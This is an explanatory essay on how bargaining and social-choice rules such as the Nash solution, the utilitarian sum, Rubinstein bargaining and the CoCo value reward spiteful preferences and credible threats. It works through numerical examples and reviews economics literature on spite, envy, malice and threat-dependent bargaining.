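# Spite as bargaining leverage: how counting preferences for harm rewards threats

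## Spiteful preferences, aggregation rules and disagreement points

Spite is a preference for another's loss for its own sake. It affects collective decisions through the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several people's preferences into one decision. Voting systems are aggregation rules, and so are the formulas that economists use to predict or recommend the terms of a bargain. Most of these formulas count a wish to see a neighbour ruined in the same way as a wish for a new roof. A party can therefore sometimes get more by wishing harm on others, pretending to, or threatening to harm them. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, but the standard rules do not. The same problem arises in proposals that would have an AI system take its values from a negotiation among people who disagree about them.

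A small example is enough to show how this works. Alice and Bob have to divide 100 units of some good that both want. Write *x* for Alice's share and *y* for Bob's. Alice's utility, meaning a number that is higher the better an outcome satisfies her preferences, is simply *x*. Bob's utility is

*y* − *s* × *x*

where *s* is his spite weight: how much of his own gain he would give up to take one unit from Alice. If *s* is 0, her share means nothing to him. If *s* is 0.25, he breaks even when he loses one unit and she loses four. At *s* = 1 he cares only about the margin between them.

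The formula is standard. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review how economists have modelled concern for others. The simplest model, which they credit to John Ledyard, adds a weighted sum of everyone else's payoffs to the player's own. The player is altruistic if the weight is positive and spiteful if it is negative. Bob's weight is −*s*. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, restricts the weight to between −1 and 1, assuming that nobody cares more about others, for good or ill, than about himself.

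### Spite and its neighbours

Indifference can look like spite to the person harmed. A burglar who empties a house usually has nothing against the owner, whereas a spiteful one would also burn whatever he couldn't carry. In the formula, if Bob has *s* = 0, he will take everything of Alice's that he can use, but he won't give up anything to destroy the rest.

Envy is closer to spite and easily confused with it. In the model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, which Capraro and colleagues discuss alongside Ledyard's, a player loses utility in proportion to how far somebody else is *ahead*. An envious Bob therefore loses nothing when he and Alice have 50 units each. A spiteful Bob with *s* = 0.5 counts Alice's 50 units as a loss of 25 to himself. If he has 70 and she has 30, he still counts a loss of 15, and the loss reaches zero only when she has nothing.

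Punishment and spite both inflict harm, but their motives differ. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) say that a punisher harms someone to change that person's future behaviour, while a spiteful person wants the harm itself. They illustrate this with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, whereas capuchin monkeys were equally likely to do so whenever the partner had more, regardless of how the partner got it. Watson and colleagues describe the capuchins as spiteful, but on the definitions used here they look envious.

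Revenge is a borderline case of spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, defines a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences "at least under some conditions". This definition includes an avenger who values a wrongdoer's suffering in itself, but not a judge who punishes only to deter. That seems right, because although an avenger's *s* depends on what Alice has done, once she has done it he will accept a loss to hurt her even if no good comes of it.

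Finally, a threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they give the threatener something, when the threatener would not otherwise do the harm. Someone who threatens to burn Alice's barn unless she pays may take no pleasure in burning it, and would leave it alone if he had no way to tell her about the threat. His *s* is then 0, because he uses the harm only to get paid.

Spite differs from the instrumental cases in that Bob would still harm Alice even if nobody could ever know and nothing could come of it. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, came close to testing this. Their subjects took part in sixteen auctions in which the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Before the final bids, everyone learned the highest bid so far. A subject who did not want to win could therefore raise his own bid to just below it, which cost the winner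 money and cost him nothing, and the winner could not tell that anyone had done it. Nearly 70% of the measured choices did either no harm or the most harm possible. Five subjects did the most harm possible at every opportunity, and six never did any. Kimbrough and Reiss also checked for something like envy. Losing bidders could buy the same item afterwards at a fixed price, and a high price would give them a reason to make the winner pay more too, but that price had no detectable effect on their spitefulness.

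The experiment with free harm shows only that *s* is above zero for a good many people. In an experiment by Watson and colleagues, each of 346 online participants could pay one point to take three from an anonymous partner or to give the partner three. About 8% paid to harm and 66% paid to help. By Bob's formula, paying to harm makes sense only if *s* is above one third. The 8% may be too high, because sixteen of the harmful participants answered a question about what they had just done, and only nine correctly reported lowering the partner's score. So a small minority will pay to harm strangers. Harming them for free seems a good deal more common, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

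### Two rules, without spite

The utilitarian sum picks the outcome with the highest total of the parties' utilities. For Alice and Bob with *s* = 0, the total is 100 however they divide the good, so every division ties and equal shares come only from a tie-breaking convention. The convention is unnecessary under the more realistic assumption that each further unit is worth less to its owner than the one before. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their share, a 50–50 division gives a total of about 14.1, a 90–10 division gives 12.6, and giving everything to one person gives 10, so the sum picks equal shares. In the simple version, where every division ties, a very small change in the utilities can determine which division the rule picks.

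The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. If Alice and Bob both get nothing when talks fail, that product is *x* × *y*. It is 2,500 at 50 each, 2,400 at 60–40 and 900 at 90–10, so the solution is again 50 each, this time with no tie to break.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the rule of multiplying the gains from three conditions that Nash thought any reasonable settlement should meet. The parties should not settle for an outcome if another would make both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. And removing outcomes that they would not have chosen should not change what they do choose. In the 100-unit example, the first two conditions are enough to determine the settlement. For asymmetrical problems, Nash rescales the two utilities so that the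 product is highest at the point (1, 1), and shows that no available outcome then has utilities adding up to more than 2. The available outcomes therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with (1, 1) on its edge. The first two conditions make (1, 1) the settlement for that square, and by the third condition it remains the settlement when the outcomes that were not available in the original problem are removed.

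Nash adds that if the parties can pay each other in money, and each values money in proportion to its amount, both end up with the same money profit. Economists call the assumption that parties can pay each other in a common unit of utility "transferable utility". Several other bargaining rules depend on it, including the CoCo value, which starts by giving each party half of the joint maximum. Here the 100 units serve as the common unit. With spite, the units still transfer one for one, but utility does not, because a unit that moves from Alice to Bob takes 1 from her utility and adds 1 + *s* to his.

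### Fallbacks, zero points and units

The disagreement point, or baseline, is what each party gets, or what a rule assumes each party gets, if there is no agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, say it is crucial because an agreement is a contender only if it leaves nobody worse off than at the disagreement point, and because a party that stands to gain little from agreeing has the stronger bargaining position.

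Suppose Alice would have 20 units if talks failed and Bob would still have none, again with *s* = 0. The product is now (*x* − 20) × *y*, which is largest when Alice gets 60 and Bob gets 40. Each gains 40 over the fallback. In general, each party gets its fallback plus half of whatever remains, so lowering Alice's fallback by two units moves one unit of the final division from her to Bob. This happens even though they reach an agreement and the fallback never takes effect.

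Sometimes there is no fact about what would happen without agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply bargaining theory to a person torn between moral theories, treating the theories as the bargainers. No real negotiation can break down in this case, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose a baseline. Their candidates, which can lead to different settlements, include the worst available result for each party, a lottery in which a randomly chosen party decides everything, and doing nothing.

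The utilitarian sum needs none of this, and the reason is how economists construct utility. Nash, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, infers a person's utilities from choices between gambles. If Bob is indifferent between a sure 50 units and a coin toss for 100 or nothing, then his utility for 50 units is halfway between his utilities for 100 and for nothing. Such choices fix the relative distances between outcomes on his utility scale, but not the scale's zero point or the size of its units. We can therefore multiply all of Bob's utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them, and still describe the same preferences.

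The two rules respond differently to that freedom:

- Multiply Bob's utilities by 10, and the sum becomes *x* + 10*y*, which is highest when Bob gets everything. The Nash product becomes ten times larger for every division, so the winning division stays the same.
- Add 100 to Bob's utilities, and every total rises by 100, which leaves the sum's choice alone. A bare product of utilities becomes *x* × (*y* + 100), which is highest when *Alice* gets everything.

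The Nash solution therefore needs a fixed zero, which the disagreement point supplies. Subtracting Bob's utility at disagreement from his utility at agreement cancels any constant added to his utility scale. The sum of utilities needs no zero, but it does need a common unit. Neither person's choices provide one, so somebody has to decide how much of Alice's satisfaction equals how much of Bob's.

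The spite weight has the same weakness. Levine points out that his coefficient depends on the units of utility, which have to be comparable between people, and he treats utility as money when analysing experiments. Similarly, if *s* is measured in units of the good, it is the number of units Bob would trade for one of Alice's, regardless of which of them enjoys a unit more.

### How spite can pay

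It makes sense to measure Bob's gain from spite in resources rather than utility. Suppose Bob acquires a spite weight of 0.5 and ends up with 60 units instead of 50. He has ten more units, but his utility, which was 50, is now 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. The lower number doesn't mean he is worse off, because the two utilities come from different functions with no common scale. Resources are also what Bob would want to compare if he had no spite and were deciding whether to acquire it.

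Spite can bring in those extra units in three ways. First, it changes how a rule scores the outcomes. Every unit Alice holds now lowers Bob's satisfaction as well as raising her own, and a rule that adds or multiplies utilities counts both effects. Bob need not do anything to her. If the rule relies on what people report, he need not even be spiteful, because feigned spite (spite that a party reports or displays but does not have) enters the formula in the same way.

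Spite can also change the disagreement point. Nash limited his 1950 theory to cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A spiteful Bob violates that condition even if he does nothing, because Alice lowers his utility merely by keeping what is hers. If he is able to damage her property, he can also affect her well-being without her consent. Once talks have failed, he would spend his own resources on wrecking her fallback only if *s* is high enough, in which case Alice has to bargain from the position he would leave her in.

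Finally, spite makes threats believable. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too, so Alice has good reason to doubt Bob's threats if he cares only about his own share. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes spite as a commitment device, because others come to believe that the agent will accept large losses in a conflict and so give in to its demands more readily. But the essay adds that a spiteful agent finds conflict less bad and winning more rewarding, and so is more likely to end up in a real fight that destroys resources on both sides.

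The ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment, shows the mechanism on a small scale. One player demands part of $10, and the other either accepts the remainder or refuses, in which case both get nothing. If Alice demands $7, accepting gives Bob a utility of 3 − 7*s* and refusing gives him 0, so he refuses whenever *s* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Real players refuse such demands often enough that most proposers ask for only 50 to 60% of the money. Levine found that fixed spite weights could not explain both the refusals and the demands. If responders had fixed weights large enough to explain their refusals, and proposers came from the same population, proposers should have demanded considerably more than they did. His model fits much better when each player's weight also depends on how spiteful the opponent seems to be. A large demand is then a sign of spite, so even a fairly generous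 player may refuse it.

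## How counting spite gives the spiteful party a larger share

Spite can raise a party's share even when neither party can attack the other. In the examples below, Alice and Bob either divide their 100 units or fail to, and neither can affect what the other holds.

### The utilitarian sum

With the utilities used so far, *x* for Alice and *y* − *s* × *x* for Bob, the total is (1 − *s*) × *x* + *y*. A unit adds 1 to the total if Bob gets it but only 1 − *s* if Alice does, so maximizing the total gives Bob all 100 units if he has any spite, even *s* = 0.01.

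The result is so extreme because every division ties without spite. Logarithmic utilities avoid the tie, as square roots did earlier. Alice's utility becomes ln *x* and Bob's becomes ln *y* − *s* × ln *x*. The spite weight now applies to Alice's satisfaction instead of her units: at *s* = 0.5, Bob would give up about 1% of his share to take 2% from hers. The total is

(1 − *s*) × ln *x* + ln *y*

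An extra unit adds (1 − *s*)/*x* to this total if Alice gets it and 1/*y* if Bob does. At the best division the two amounts are equal, since otherwise moving a little from one to the other would raise the total. Alice therefore has (1 − *s*) units for every one of Bob's, and her fraction of the whole is

(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)

At *s* = 0.5 she gets a third instead of half. At *s* = 1, Bob's displeasure exactly cancels her enjoyment and she gets nothing. Above 1, everything she has lowers the total, so destroying a good that only she could use would give a higher total than letting her have it.

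Spite weights from several people add up. Suppose ten people each have a spite weight of 0.1 towards Alice, so each would give up 1% of his own share only if that took away at least 10% of hers. None of them hates her much, but together they reduce her weight in the sum to zero.

All of this assumes that nobody rescales Bob's utility. As the sum needs a common unit anyway, one could stretch or shrink each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Logarithms don't allow this, because the logarithm of zero is infinitely low, but square roots do. If each person's utility from their own share is its square root, and Bob's spite weight is 0.5, the plain sum gives Alice 20 units. The rescaled sum gives her 50. Bob's utility runs from −10*s*, when Alice has everything, to 10, when he does, so rescaling divides it by 10 × (1 + *s*), whereas it divides Alice's by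 only 10. Multiplying the new total by 10 × (1 + *s*) and dropping a constant leaves

(1 + *s*) × √*x* + √*y* − *s* × √*x* = √*x* + √*y*

and the spite has gone. With a third person, Carol, whom nobody resents, the same rescaling makes spite a bad investment. At *s* = 0.5, Alice and Bob get about 23.5 units each and Carol gets 53, where all three would have had 33 without spite. So spite pays under the sum only if the scale lets Bob add his feelings about Alice on top of an already full say about himself.

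### The Nash bargaining solution

Rescaling makes no difference to the Nash solution, so it cannot remove the advantage there. Suppose that both parties get nothing if they fail to agree, and go back to the linear utilities. Bob's utility at disagreement is zero, because he has no units and Alice has none for him to resent. The rule then maximises

*x* × (*y* − *s* × *x*) = *x* × (100 − (1 + *s*) × *x*)

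which is largest when Alice's fraction is 1/(2(1 + *s*)). At *s* = 1 she gets 25 units and Bob gets 75. His utility is then 75 − 25 = 50, which is what he would have had from an even split without spite, and it comes to 50 for every other value of *s* too. In effect, Alice compensates Bob in full for the annoyance of seeing her with anything.

She has to do so because of the offers he would turn down. If Bob gets *y*, his utility is *y* − *s* × (100 − *y*), and this is negative whenever his fraction of the whole is below *s*/(1 + *s*). He would then rather see both of them with nothing. His utility can also be written as

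(1 + *s*) × (*y* − 100 × *s*/(1 + *s*))

The factor (1 + *s*) multiplies the Nash product by the same amount for every division, so it doesn't affect which division maximizes the product. Without that factor, the product is the same as if Bob had no spite and a fallback of 100 × *s*/(1 + *s*) units. At *s* = 1, the fallback is 50 units, so Bob gets 50 plus half of the remaining 50, for a total of 75.

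| Bob's spite weight | Smallest share Bob accepts | Alice's units, Nash solution | Alice's units, sum with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 40 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

(The last two columns assume different utilities, so they don't show which of the two rules is more vulnerable.)

Bolle and Otto, in *Role-dependent Social Preferences* (2016), derive the same threshold, which they call a "psychological outside option", and extend it to cases where the parties have something to fall back on. Their formula implies that spite adds *s*/(1 + *s*) of the surplus to Bob's real fallback, where the surplus is what agreement creates beyond the two fallbacks. If Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units and would each have 20 without a deal, the surplus is 60. A spite weight of 1 raises Bob's effective fallback from 20 to 50, and he gets 65 units to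 Alice's 35. If they would hold all 100 units between them without a deal, spite gains him nothing, because a deal can't create anything new for Alice that he might resent.

A refusal threshold does not show that someone is unkind in general. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, model ultimatum-game players who have feelings about the other player's payoff and also consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do. In the model, some spite is both necessary and sufficient for refusing a positive offer. (Their "spite" is a dislike of being behind, which this report calls envy.) Moral reasoning alone never leads to refusal, but it raises the lowest offer that a slightly spiteful player will accept. When they estimate the model on data from an earlier experiment, they find two types of people who refuse low offers. One type would keep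 everything if they could divide the money alone, and the other would give away a substantial part.

### When both sides are spiteful

If Alice also has a spite weight, *a*, and Bob's is *b*, her fraction in the sum with logarithms becomes (1 − *b*)/(2 − *a* − *b*). Equal weights below 1 therefore restore the even split. But while both weights are below 1, each party still gets a larger share by raising its own weight.

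The same is true of the Nash solution. Each side behaves as if it had a fallback, *a*/(1 + *a*) of the whole for Alice and *b*/(1 + *b*) for Bob, and they share the rest equally. Alice's fraction is therefore

½ × (1 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − *b*/(1 + *b*))

If Bob's weight is 0.5 and Alice has no spite, she gets 33 units. If she matches his weight, she gets 50, and if she raises hers to 1, she gets 58. Bob can then restore the even split by raising his weight to 1 too. Neither will now accept less than 50, so the even split is the only deal left, and both are indifferent between taking it and having nothing. If either raises their weight further, no deal is possible.

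In general, the two thresholds fit into the 100 units only if *a*/(1 + *a*) + *b*/(1 + *b*) is at most 1, which simplifies to *a* × *b* ≤ 1.

Because the limit applies to the product of the two weights, the lower one party's weight is, the higher the other's can be. If Bob's weight stays at 0.5, Alice can raise hers to 2 and take 67 units. Bob then can't gain by changing his weight, since raising it would end the deal and lowering it would give Alice more. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is stable in this way, however unequal the division, provided that the parties still accept a deal when they are indifferent. If the parties could choose their weights, each would want to commit to a high one first and leave the other to adapt.

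Bolle and Otto similarly conclude that both players do better "with as much spite as possible", as long as their effective fallbacks don't add up to more than the pie. In practice, neither knows how much weight the other puts on spite, so each has to balance a larger share against a higher risk of ending up with nothing. Some deals that would have left both sides with more resources will then fail.

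The evidence that spite shifts real bargains in this way is suggestive at best. Bolle and Otto reanalysed a 1991 experiment by Ken Binmore and colleagues in which one player had a fallback worth 4% of the pie and the other had one worth 36% or 64%. They could explain the results fairly well by assuming spite weights of 0.7 to 1.2 for the weak player and 0.2 to 0.7 for the strong one. They then applied these weights to a second experiment, by Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich, in which the stronger side should have averaged 60% without spite. Their model predicted 53%, and the actual figure was about 57%, so the model got the direction right but predicted roughly twice the actual effect. Nobody measured the players' spite in either experiment, and Anbarci and Feltovich explain their own results by a dislike of unequal outcomes.

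### Malice and delay

The Nash solution specifies a settlement but not how the parties reach it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein provided a procedure in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1. A responder who refuses a proposal makes the next one, and each round of delay multiplies the value of any share by a discount factor δ. With δ = 0.9, a share received next round is worth 90% of the same share received now.

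The proposer only has to offer what the responder could get by refusing and proposing next, which is δ times a proposer's share. If a proposer's share is *p*, then *p* = 1 − δ × *p*, so *p* = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%, and the responder accepts at once.

Guha (2016), in *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, gives one player an extra payoff κ in every round in which the other gets nothing, regardless of what the malicious player gets. Let Bob be the malicious player and let Alice propose first. If Bob refuses, he enjoys κ right away and makes his own proposal in the next round, so Alice has to offer him κ on top of the discounted value of that proposal. When it is Bob's turn, he still only has to leave Alice δ times her own proposer's share. Writing *x* for that share,

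*x* = 1 − κ − δ × (1 − δ × *x*)

and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (1 − δ − κ)/(1 − δ²)

With δ = 0.9 and a malice payoff of κ = 0.05, or one twentieth of the pie per round, Alice gets about 26%, half of the 53% she would get without Bob's malice. Bob never collects the payoff, because they still agree in the first round. Much less malice is enough to cancel Alice's advantage from moving first, since Bob gets more than half whenever κ exceeds (1 − δ)²/2, which is 0.005 here.

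The effect is so large because Bob could go on refusing. If he refused for ever, he would receive κ in every round, worth κ/(1 − δ) in total, or half a pie in the example. Guha's formula can be rearranged as

*x* = (1 − κ/(1 − δ)) × 1/(1 + δ)

In other words, Bob first gets what refusing forever would be worth to him, and the two then split the remaining half as ordinary players would, with Alice taking 53% of it. In the Nash solution, a spite weight of 1 also gave Bob an effective fallback of half, and Alice got 25%.

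The malice payoff, however, accumulates each round, so the value of refusing for ever grows without limit as the players become more patient and δ approaches 1. With κ still at 0.05, raising δ to 0.94 leaves Alice with less than 9% of the pie, and at 0.95 refusing for ever is worth as much to Bob as the whole pie. Guha's solution therefore requires κ to be below 1 − δ. In the published version of the paper, Guha (2018) contrasts this with ordinary spite, where a player's displeasure depends on how much the other ends up with. Players who are spiteful in this sense can still reach a deal however patient they are, because they collect no payoffs while they wait.

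In another version, Guha makes malice depend on the size of the final shares as well. This replaces κ in the formula with κ/(1 + κ) and raises Alice's share in the example from 26% to 28%.

If Alice is malicious too, with a payoff of μ per round, her share as first proposer becomes

(1 − δ − κ + δ × μ)/(1 − δ²)

Equal malice brings the division closer to even. With δ = 0.9 and both payoffs from malice at 0.04, Alice gets 50.5% instead of 53%, because Bob can refuse first. Alice does better than in the game without malice only if her payoff from malice, μ, is larger than κ/δ, where κ is Bob's, so she has to be somewhat more malicious than he is. If μ is 0.02 and κ is 0.05, she gets 36%.

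This solution holds only if κ + μ is below 1 − δ. Dividing both sides by 1 − δ shows that the two players' values of endless refusal must add up to less than the pie, much as the spite weights had to satisfy *a* × *b* ≤ 1. Guha (2019) shows in *Malice and patience in Rubinstein bargaining* that players who are too malicious and too patient to meet this condition never agree. A known deadline after which the pie disappears doesn't help, because each would still rather see the other get nothing. If failing to agree brings a fine, some of them settle, but only at the deadline, and infinitely patient players hold out against any feasible one-time fine. Guha suggests that this may explain why some property disputes never end.

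### Envy stops at half

Kohler (2012), in *Envy can promote more equal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, puts envious players into the same game. Each loses α units of utility for every unit by which the other is ahead. Envy also makes a player refuse low offers, so his share rises with his envy. If δ = 0.9, Alice has no envy and Bob has α = 1, Kohler's formula gives Alice 50.2% instead of 53%. But if the two are equally patient, Bob's envy, however strong, can't push her share below half.

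Guha attributes the difference to two facts about an envious Bob. He stops minding Alice's share once he has as much as she does, and he gets no satisfaction from a round in which both have nothing. The contrast is starker under the Nash solution, where an envy weight of 1 with no spite leaves the division at 50–50, but a spite weight of 1 cuts Alice's share to 25. Envy has no effect there because it only counts against divisions that give Alice more than half, which the rule would not have picked anyway.

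Envy can also help the party who is ahead. If Alice's envy is α = 1 and Bob has none, her share as first proposer rises to about 55%. She feels no envy under that agreement, but she would under the counter-offer Bob would otherwise make, so he would have to offer her more in that round. If both have α = 1, she gets 51%. *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining* (Kohler and Schlag, 2019) adds guilt, a dislike of being ahead, and finds that strong guilt leads to an equal split however envious the players are.

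Real players tend towards equal splits, but either envy or malice could explain the averages. Kohler collects results from experiments with very impatient bargaining, in which a refusal either cut the pie to a sixth of its value or left a one-in-six chance that the game would go on. Rubinstein's solution gives the first proposer 86% of the pie, but in two such experiments proposers asked for 57% and 55% on average. Kohler's model can match these figures if both players have an envy of about 2.3 or 3.7. Guha's formula for two equally malicious players also matches them if malice is worth about a third of the pie per round. A better test would be whether responders as patient as the proposer ever get clearly more than half, which Kohler's model rules out and Guha's allows.

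### When spite depends on the opponent, or the opponent can leave

In Guha's and Kohler's models, each player's attitude to the other is fixed. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, let it depend on how the player feels the other is treating him. They distinguish a player's intrinsic altruism or spite from his "global" level, which is the level after he reacts to his opponent. They find, as Guha does, that a player's share rises with his own global spite and falls with his opponent's. They also relate the game to an asymmetric Nash solution, in which each player's gain has an exponent representing his bargaining power, and find that these exponents depend on both players' preferences.

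Their results differ from Guha's on intrinsic spite, which can raise or lower a player's share depending on his attitude to the opponent. They also find that a more positive attitude to the opponent raises a player's share if he is by nature the more altruistic of the two, and lowers it if he is the less altruistic. This makes sense if attitude works as in Levine's model, where the weight a player puts on his opponent's payoff is a mixture of his own nature and his opponent's. A kind player who takes more account of a harsh opponent's nature becomes harsher himself and so gets a larger share.

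All of these models also assume two parties who can bargain only with each other. Kohler points out that anyone would rather bargain with a partner who isn't envious, and the same presumably goes for spite. If people can choose whom to deal with, a reputation for spite may hurt a party more than it helps. In *Altruism, Spite and Competition in Bargaining Games*, Montero studies a game in which players compete for partners and chance decides who proposes. If the players are sufficiently patient, the most altruistic one gets the highest material payoff. This advantage shrinks as patience increases further, and among perfectly patient players neither altruism nor spite affects what they get.

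## How a threat of harm moves the disagreement point

Now suppose that Alice owns a barn worth 60 units, separate from the 100 that she and Bob are dividing. Bob can burn it down if talks fail, but he would lose 10 units by doing so. He has no spite and would gain nothing from the fire. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory of bargaining to situations like this one, where the parties can make threats.

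Abreu and Pearce (2007) summarise his two-stage model in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*. In the first stage, each party independently chooses a threat, which is what it will do if they don't reach an agreement. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. In the second stage, the parties get the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point. Neither party has to carry out its threat if they agree, but the model assumes that neither can back out of its threat if they don't.

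If Bob threatens nothing, both parties fall back on zero and get 50 units each. If he threatens to burn the barn, Alice's fallback is −60 and Bob's is −10. An agreement then creates 100 units and also averts losses of 70, so it is worth 170 to the two of them. Each gets half of that, or 85, on top of the fallback:

- Alice gets −60 + 85 = 25.
- Bob gets −10 + 85 = 75.

Bob gains 25 units without destroying the barn. In general, a threat that would reduce Alice's payoff by *h* and Bob's by *c* if carried out gains him (*h* − *c*)/2, so he benefits from any threat that would hurt her more than him.

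Because only the gap between *h* and *c* matters, Bob's best threat may be one that would badly hurt them both. Suppose he could instead start a feud in which Alice would lose 200 units and he would lose 140. The gap is 60 instead of 50, so he should threaten the feud, which gets him 80 units. If talks then fail, they lose 340 units together instead of 70.

Alice can make threats too. If she could destroy 30 of Bob's units while losing 10 of her own, the disagreement point would be (−70, −40), and she would get 35 units instead of 25. If her threat were as effective as his, they would each get 50 again, but both would lose much more if negotiations broke down. She could also fireproof the barn, which would be worth up to 25 units to her but would add nothing to the total they divide.

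### The CoCo value

When the parties can pay each other in a common unit, one formula gives the division. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) named it the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Each party starts with half of the most that the two could earn together. Then the loser of an imaginary contest, in which each tries only to finish as far ahead of the other as possible, pays the winner half of the winner's lead. Bob can finish 50 units ahead by burning the barn (−10 against −60), and Alice can do nothing about it, so she pays him 25 and the division is again 25 to 75. The paper notes that the solutions Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten worked out for such games all give the same result if side payments are possible.

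In their own example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they can sell 100. If both choose the same place, they split its customers. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. Together they earn the most, $240, if the second seller has the beach to himself, so each starts with $120. In the contest for the lead, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. The second seller is $50 ahead, so the adjustment is $25 and the CoCo value is $95 to $145. Unlike burning a barn, the "threat" of going to the beach is what each seller would do anyway without an agreement, because the beach earns each of them more whatever the other does.

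Kalai and Kalai also derive the value from axioms. A shorter paper of theirs, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), gives five for games in which both players know all the payoffs:

- **Efficiency:** the players' values add up to the most they could earn together.
- **Payoff dominance:** a player who comes out ahead in every possible outcome must not get the smaller value.
- **Shift invariance:** adding a constant to a player's payoffs in every outcome adds the same constant to that player's value.
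- **Redundant strategies:** a new option that only mixes existing ones at random changes nothing.
- **Monotonicity:** an extra option never lowers its owner's value.

Together, these conditions force the rule to reward Bob for being able to burn the barn, even though none of them mentions threats and each looks harmless. To see how, suppose Alice gains an extra option, a button that gives her 25 units and Bob 75 whatever he does. By monotonicity, the button can't lower Alice's value, and since the total is still 100, it can't raise Bob's. Now suppose Bob loses every option except burning the barn. By monotonicity again, this can't raise his value either.

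Only two outcomes are now possible. If Alice presses the button, she gets 25 and Bob gets 75. If she doesn't, she gets −60 and he gets −10. Bob is 50 units ahead in both, so payoff dominance and shift invariance require his value to exceed hers by at least 50. Since the total is 100, he must get at least 75. Neither change to the game could have raised his value, so he must also get at least 75 in the original game. A matching argument gives Alice at least 25, because she can always limit his lead to 50.

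In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor objects that a rule like the CoCo value encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other. If Bob gains the ability to do something that he is indifferent to but that Alice would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value awards him an extra $500. The results in the hot-dog example are acceptable only because the sellers have no such options.

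Diffractor would drop the monotonicity axiom, which says that gaining an option never makes a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. If somebody fits a wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes the driver worse off. Similarly, Alice might pay a good deal to someone who was bound to burn her barn unless she pressed a button, but that doesn't mean she should pay as much to Bob, who could leave it alone.

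Monotonicity has some merit, though. Kalai and Kalai argue that an arbitrator should reward people for revealing their options, or at least not punish them, since that is how the arbitrator finds the best joint plan. If Bob knew how to get 120 units out of the same land, it would be a pity if he kept quiet for fear of a smaller share. But the axiom applies equally to a better way of farming and a better way of burning barns.

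A commenter on Diffractor's post defends the axiom differently, arguing that a driver who is free to choose any policy can decide to go straight if talks fail, whether or not he has a steering wheel. Having the wheel then does him no harm. This seems right for a driver who can commit to such a decision. The dispute over the axiom is therefore partly about whether Bob can commit to doing something he will not want to do when the time comes.

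### Three or more parties

With three people, the threatener can collect from each of his victims. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) defines a value for any number of players that counts what each player contributes, the losses he can inflict, and what he would lose himself by inflicting them. For two players, it equals the CoCo value. Two of the paper's axioms are enough to extend the example to three people: the value of a game made up of two unrelated games is the sum of their values, and a player with no part in a game gets nothing from it.

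Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob, and all three must consent before they can share the 100 units. Without threats they get 33 each. Bob's threat to burn Alice's barn is a separate game that moves 25 units from Alice to Bob and does not involve Carol, so Alice ends up with 8 units, Bob with 58 and Carol with 33. If Carol also has a barn that Bob can burn on the same terms, he takes 25 units from her too and ends up with 83.

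*On the difficulty of extending the coco value to games* (2019) shows that the five two-player axioms contradict each other for more than two players once one adds a mild requirement about dummy players.

### Whether Bob would really do it

The analysis so far assumes that Alice believes Bob would burn the barn. Once talks have failed, burning it would only make him 10 units worse off. If he has no spite and has not committed himself to the threat, he will leave the barn alone. If Alice knows this, the disagreement point stays at zero for both and she still gets half.

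If he is spiteful, burning the barn changes his utility by −10 + 60 × *s*, which is positive if *s* is above 1/6. He would then burn it after negotiations broke down, even if he had never said he would. Strictly speaking, this makes his statement a warning instead of a threat, but it moves the disagreement point just as far.

Alice's share changes abruptly. The table gives her share of the 100 units under the Nash solution, using the fallback that Bob would actually carry out.

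| Bob's motives | Bob can't burn the barn | Bob can burn the barn |
|---|---|---|
| No spite, not bound | 50 | 50 |
| No spite, bound to burn it | n/a | 25 |
| Spite weight 0.1, not bound | 45 | 45 |
| Spite weight 0.2, not bound | 42 | 11 |

Bob's spite weight passes 1/6 between 0.1 and 0.2, and at that point Alice's payoff drops from about 43 units to about 13. The drop of 30 is half the value of the barn, because at exactly 1/6 Bob's pleasure in her loss makes up for the 10 units he spends carrying out the threat, while her loss from it is unchanged. A spiteful Bob therefore does better than a Bob who has only bound himself to carry out the threat and must count the 10 units as a loss.

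This also means that a small amount of spite can greatly strengthen the bargaining position of someone who has an effective way to do harm. A weight of 0.2 would not have led anyone to pay to harm a stranger in the experiment by Watson and colleagues.

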